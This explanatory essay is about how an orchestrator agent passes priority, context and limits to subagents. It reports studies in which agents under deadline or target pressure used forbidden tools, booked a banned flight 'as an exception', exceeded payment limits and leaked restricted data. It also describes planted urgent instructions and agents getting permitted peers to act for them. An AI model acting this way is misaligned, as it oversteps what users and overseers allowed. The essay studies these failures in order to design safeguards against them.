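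Later studies are encouraging but have the same limitation. Starmer and colleagues (2023) followed the introduction of I-PASS at 32 hospitals, where the rate of handover-related adverse events that doctors reported fell by 47 percent. Doctors' reports are weaker evidence than the systematic review of records in the first study. Parent and colleagues (2018) introduced a version of I-PASS in eight intensive care units in a random order. Clinicians were less likely to feel that a poor handover had left them unprepared, but there was no clear change in how long patients stayed in intensive care or on a ventilator.

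### Who may change a label

The four schemes give the power to change a label to different people or programs:

| Scheme | Who sets the label | Who may change it | How it travels | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ratings | Authorised federal agencies | Commerce, or whoever placed the order | Each firm copies it onto its own orders | Firms forget or misunderstand the duty to copy it |
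| Google's criticality | Engineers, usually in the system nearest the user | Engineers, at specific points | Software copies it to later requests | Minor requests inherit a high level |
| Priority inheritance | The system's programmers | The operating system, while another task waits | From the waiting task to the one it waits for | Programmers leave it off |
| I-PASS severity | The outgoing doctor | The next doctor, after a new assessment | Doctors state it at each handover | The doctor's judgement may be wrong |

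Setting the label at the top and copying it down the chain would fix much of the confusion between local and global importance. In the earlier example, the orchestrator judged the contract review far more important than formatting the report, but C and E both received messages saying their tasks were critical. If the orchestrator had labelled the review "high" and the formatting "low", and software had copied those labels, C would have received "high" and E "low".

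B's other subtasks, such as the price table, would also receive "high". Netflix's rule lets B lower the label for them. B doesn't need to raise it, because a subtask that serves only the review can't matter more to the user than the review. In the earlier example with 27 tasks, 9 ended up critical because every agent gave that label to its heaviest part. If an agent could use the label only when its own task already had it, just one task would be critical, the one with the greatest global weight.

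That leaves the template that the client's purchasing system requires. E's task gets the label "low" from the formatting, although the report is worthless without the template. Priority inheritance would raise the task to "high", because the report has to wait for it. The increase would come from a recorded dependency, so E couldn't get it just by claiming that its task is important.

But somebody has to record that dependency. While Pathfinder's operating system recorded which task was waiting for the lock, an orchestrator's plan may mention the template only in a sentence, or the user may not have mentioned it at all.

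A label with only a few levels is easier to copy and define, but it can't show how much more one task matters than another. In the additive example, C's search was twelve times as important as E's template, and the labels "high" and "low" would be the same whether the ratio were two or two hundred. Those labels are enough to decide which of the two tasks to drop, but not how many more passes C should make through the contract.

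### What an agent would do with the label

Agent systems could easily have software copy priority labels, as Google does. Defence ratings depend on people to copy them, and they often fail at that step. If a model copied a label into 95 percent of its briefs, the label would reach the third hop 86 percent of the time and the sixth hop 74 percent. A program that attaches the label to every delegation call wouldn't lose it at all, and the model could still write the rest of the brief freely.

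Getting the receiver to act on the label is harder. Google's servers reject a SHEDDABLE request because their code compares levels, and the operating system runs whichever task has the highest number. A defence supplier has to follow a regulation that spells out what DO requires, and can face prison for violating it. A language model that reads "priority: high" usually has no rule for what to do with it, though the executors that obeyed the stop label in the experiment described earlier did.

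Developers can have code read the label instead of relying on the model to interpret it. A program could give a "high" task a larger budget, run it on a stronger model, or send its result to a second agent for checking. If money ran short, the program could cancel the "low" tasks first, as Google does.

A quota can carry over to AI agents even though the threat of prosecution doesn't. An orchestrator could let B use at most 40,000 of its 100,000 tokens on work labelled "high". If B labelled everything "high", it would have to stop after 40,000 tokens, because the other 60,000 would be available only for work with a lower label. A program can enforce this limit without determining whether B exaggerated.

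Even a label that arrives intact and takes effect affects only which work goes ahead. This is true of Google's levels, priority inheritance and the numbers on Hermes's task cards. A DO rating gets the Navy's chips made sooner, but the chip maker can't tell from it which defects would ruin a navigation system. Putting C's search at the front of the queue would only have produced the same inadequate answer earlier.

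I-PASS comes closest to what C needs, because it combines a label with a summary and a contingency plan. A doctor who hears "watcher" also hears what might go wrong and what to do about it. B could likewise attach the client's condition to the copied label, along with a contingency plan: "If the clause refers to another document, read it, and if that document is missing, put this at the top of your report."

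## When is it better not to tell the subagent?

An orchestrator can leave out a task's importance when it wouldn't affect any of the subagent's decisions, and should sometimes leave out why the task matters because the reason is confidential. Deadlines and performance targets are riskier to pass on, because agents broke more rules under pressure in several experiments.

### Workers that never learn the higher goal

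One argument for saying little comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) arranged learning programs in a feudal hierarchy. Each manager sets a task for the sub-manager below it, which sets a smaller task for the next one down, and only the lowest level acts in the world.

In Dayan and Hinton's system, a manager rewards its sub-manager for completing the assigned task, whether or not this helps the manager with its own task. They call this reward hiding. They combine it with information hiding, so the sub-manager never learns what task its manager received.

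They tested the method on a 32-by-32-square maze with a goal in an unknown place. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, and gave every area a manager. A mid-level manager can order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal inside the current area. It gradually learns which order works best for each combination of the agent's position and the command from above.

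Hiding the higher goal keeps this learning problem small. A middle manager has to distinguish 20 situations, from four positions in its area and five possible commands. If it also had to consider the command its own manager had received, there could be 100, and every further level would multiply the number by five. Reward hiding also helps, because a sub-manager can learn to go south well before the system has found the goal.

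The feudal system was slower than ordinary learning at first, because many of its moves didn't carry out the higher-level orders. Later it learned to reach the goal much more quickly. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching the old place but then explored efficiently, because it already knew how to get around. They had made little effort to tune either system and advise care in interpreting the results.

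The method has trouble when a manager chooses a bad subgoal. If the manager orders a search in the wrong part of the maze, the sub-manager can't detect the mistake and keeps searching until a time limit stops it. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a sub-manager with access to the higher task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager.

C is in the same position. B told it to find the termination clause and it did, so under reward hiding C would earn its full reward while the client signed a contract it couldn't afford to leave. In the maze, the manager that gave the bad order does badly, and over hundreds of attempts it learns to give better ones. AIhub's *theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a later proof that this kind of learning reaches the correct solution at every level of the hierarchy. But the proof only guarantees long-run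 results, so it doesn't protect a client who signs only once.

The argument about size also applies poorly to language models. C doesn't have to learn from scratch what to do in each new combination of task and purpose, because it already learned in training to use a sentence like the client's condition. The extra sentence uses some tokens and a little attention.

### When a role needs to know

The PerspectiveGap benchmark by Sun and colleagues scores briefs by a "need-only" rule, under which each role gets exactly the information it needs for its job. Models tested on the benchmark often sent agents too much. Irrelevant text can make a subagent's work worse, and information meant for another role can help it cheat. For example, a coder that sees the reviewer's checklist might write code that passes the checklist and does little else.

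Under this rule, C needs to know its task's importance if that could change what it does. Rearranging the earlier rule for another pass through the contract, p × L > c, gives a threshold for the loss from a wrong answer:

L > c / p.

If the pass costs 50 cents and has a 5 percent chance of changing the answer, it is worth running only when an error would cost more than $10. C can't tell whether an error would cost $5 or $40,000, so it needs to be told.

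Now suppose B asks C to copy the supplier's registration number from the first page. If a second look has one chance in a million of changing the answer and also costs 50 cents, the threshold is $500,000. Nothing in this contract is worth that much, so C should copy the number without a second look, and B can leave out the stakes. B can still check the number itself if necessary.

But the clause search also looked like a lookup, so before leaving out the stakes, B could consider what C might find that should change C's next step. Little besides a missing page should do so if the task is "copy clause 14 word for word", but a second clause, a schedule or a side letter could if the task is "find out how the client can leave".

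Sometimes a subagent needs the reason for a task but shouldn't have it. Suppose B sends the search to an agent at another firm. The client's condition is part of its negotiating position, and a supplier that learned of it could charge more for an easy exit. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks requiring a lot of context expose more private information, while tasks that need little can more easily go to less trusted agents.

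B could turn the reason into a rule, such as "list every cost of leaving in the first two years, including costs in the schedules". C would then check Schedule 3 without learning the client's limit. The rule would help less with the side letter, which B didn't foresee.

### Deadlines, targets and forbidden tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a safe tool and a forbidden one, and presented both as able to complete the task. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish only by using the forbidden one.

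Each of the 979 scenarios was run with six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources and threats to replace the agent. An agent that held out received up to 12 messages of increasing intensity. In the deadline version, the time left shrank from more than six months to less than an hour and the stated consequences of delay got worse, so the messages raised urgency and importance together.

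On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure messages and 46.9 percent with them. OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2 to 10.5 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.7 to 77.8 percent. When asked directly, the models almost always answered that they weren't allowed to use the tool, so they knew the rule.

The stated stakes may not account for the whole increase. Without pressure messages, an agent had up to 12 turns to break the rule. With all of them, it had up to 156, while the safe tool kept failing. The senders also rose in rank, from automated systems to senior executives. A fairer test would compare these agents with others that received 12 calm reminders, all from the same person. For some models, over 90 percent of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, so the messages probably had some effect.

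*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) also describes tests in which rules conflicted with an agent's goal. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using a plane, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The request stressed urgency, and the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the same task came without any mention of urgency, the agent replied that no permitted route existed.

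Across the scenarios, GPT-4o passed 71.1 percent of rule checks under low pressure and 54.5 percent under high pressure. Its success rate, which counts goals reached by breaking rules as successes, rose from 60.9 to 69.0 percent. Neither stating the rules more prominently nor asking the model to check its own plan for violations reduced the fall in compliance.

Jiang and Tang then shielded the part of the agent that makes plans from signs of urgency and from failing tools. With shielding, Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell by 12.5 percentage points instead of 22.4, while GPT-4o's fell by 14.6 instead of 16.6. The shielding helped Gemini much more, but we can't tell from this test how much of the effect came from hiding urgency and how much from hiding the tool failures.

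A deadline can also harm work when no agent is tempted to use a forbidden tool. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated company workflows with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. In one workflow, agents had to send a contract to a suitable reviewer, and in 149 of 240 runs they bypassed the reviewer who had access to the relevant company policy. Of the changes the researchers tried, removing time pressure most improved both the choice of reviewer and the detection of the decisive clause. This experiment is the closest of these to the supplier case, and it suggests that "I need this in ten minutes" could make C more likely to miss Schedule 3.

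In another of their workflows, several service agents paid compensation to the same customer, and their combined payments exceeded the company's limit in 47 of 60 runs. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents made larger payments and checked the payment history less often.

Models respond very differently to performance targets. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios with such targets and found violation rates from zero to 62.8 percent. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports that as targets rose over 30 simulated periods, some agents began to break rules they had previously followed, while others kept complying.

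These are good reasons to be careful with deadlines and targets, but weaker reasons to withhold an explanation. C can learn what to look for from the client's condition, but not from a threat or a shrinking deadline. B can also tell C that failure is acceptable, for example by writing "if the files don't contain the answer, say so, and an incomplete report is fine". The agents in *PropensityBench* could give up on a task, but they then only received the next pressure message.

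A deadline is useful to C if C can act on it, perhaps by sending the cost of leaving before the rest of the summary. If C can't, B or the dispatcher can track the deadline and leave it out of the brief.

### Importance is not permission

Suppose B writes that the clause search is critical, and C finds that the side letter is missing. C has access to the user's mailbox, which it was given for another purpose. It could search the mailbox for the letter or ask the supplier for a copy in the user's name. Either might work, but the user hasn't agreed to either. The importance of the task is a reason for C to read the contract twice and report the gap prominently, but it doesn't entitle C to use the mailbox.

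C usually can't check whether a claim of urgency is true, because it sees only its brief and the files. An attacker who hides an instruction in one of those files can call it urgent as easily as B can. Jiang and Tang say that researchers who test whether models can be pushed into breaking rules often use urgent commands and invented emergencies.

A subagent may not be suspicious enough to resist an improper request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks permission for an action can ask another agent that has permission to carry it out. The second agent may well treat the request as legitimate, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

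If a claim of importance can only increase effort, a false one wastes at most C's budget, but if it can also unlock the mailbox, the damage could extend to everything inside. Not letting such claims unlock the mailbox does much less harm to an honest sender, because B can pass the request up the chain and the user can grant access. The delay could be serious in a real emergency, so an operator who expects emergencies should decide beforehand who may grant wider access and for how long.

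A handoff needs to state limits separately because passing on the goal doesn't automatically pass on the limits. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, describes a chain in which the goal survives every handoff while the limit on what the agents may do weakens and then disappears. If B puts more emphasis on the task's importance but forgets to pass on "don't contact the supplier", C becomes more motivated without knowing about the restriction.

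In one of Ma and colleagues' workflows, agents passed restricted information to an unauthorised requester in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist agent could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did. When the researchers changed the workflow to send the requester's permissions with the delegated task, there were no unauthorised disclosures in 20 new runs with a single model, and every run still produced a response.

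In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a separate program, not the model, decides whether to allow each upload, email, memory write or new delegation the model proposes. With a check like this, C can't open the mailbox without the program's approval, even if the word "critical" persuades it to try.

High stakes can be a reason for tighter limits. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email outside the company. C might be free to read another schedule but need the user's approval to write to the supplier. The case for asking is stronger when the contract is more important.

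### When everything is important

Suppose the orchestrator has 100,000 tokens for ten subtasks. An ordinary attempt at each takes 6,000 tokens. The clause search and the check of the supplier's finances need 20,000 each to be done properly, and the other eight gain almost nothing from extra work. If every subagent told that its task is important uses 20,000 tokens, the results are:

| Subtasks marked important | Tokens used | Of the two that matter, how many get enough |
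|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 0 |
| All ten | 100,000 | 0, if they come last |
| Only the two | 88,000 | 2 |

If all ten subtasks are marked, the first five use up the budget and the other five never start. Splitting the budget equally wouldn't help, because each subtask would get 10,000 tokens, which is half of what each of the two important ones needs.

Telling the subagents nothing also fails here, and leaves 40,000 tokens unused. The example depends on subagents working harder when told that a task matters, which is better established for writing than for searching. But it shows why the orchestrator should compare its subtasks before it describes any of them as important. A 40-token sentence explaining the priority in each of the two important briefs would use only 80 of the 100,000 tokens.

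### Three briefs for the clause search

B could send C any of these:

1. "Find the termination clause in the supplier contract and summarise it."
2. "Find the termination clause in the supplier contract and summarise it. Priority: high."
3. "Find the termination clause in the supplier contract and summarise it. Priority: high. The client will sign on Friday only if it can leave within a year at little cost. If we miss a charge for leaving early, it could be stuck in a contract that it can't afford to leave."

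With the plain brief, C can decide which passage counts as the termination clause and how to summarise it. It has no reason to read past clause 14, and if it notices the reference to Schedule 3, it has to guess whether the reference matters.

With the label, C can choose to do more work. It might reread the clause, search for "exit" and "cancellation", or write a longer summary. But C still hasn't been told whether the client is worried about the notice period, the cost or the grounds for termination, so some of the extra work may go into the wrong issue.

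The full brief lets C decide where to look and when to stop. It can open Schedule 3 because the schedule may contain a charge, skip the rules on supplier bankruptcy, and finish once it knows what leaving in the first year would cost. When it finds no side letter, it can work out that the letter might change that cost and say at the top of its report that the letter is missing. It still has no permission to ask the supplier for the letter.
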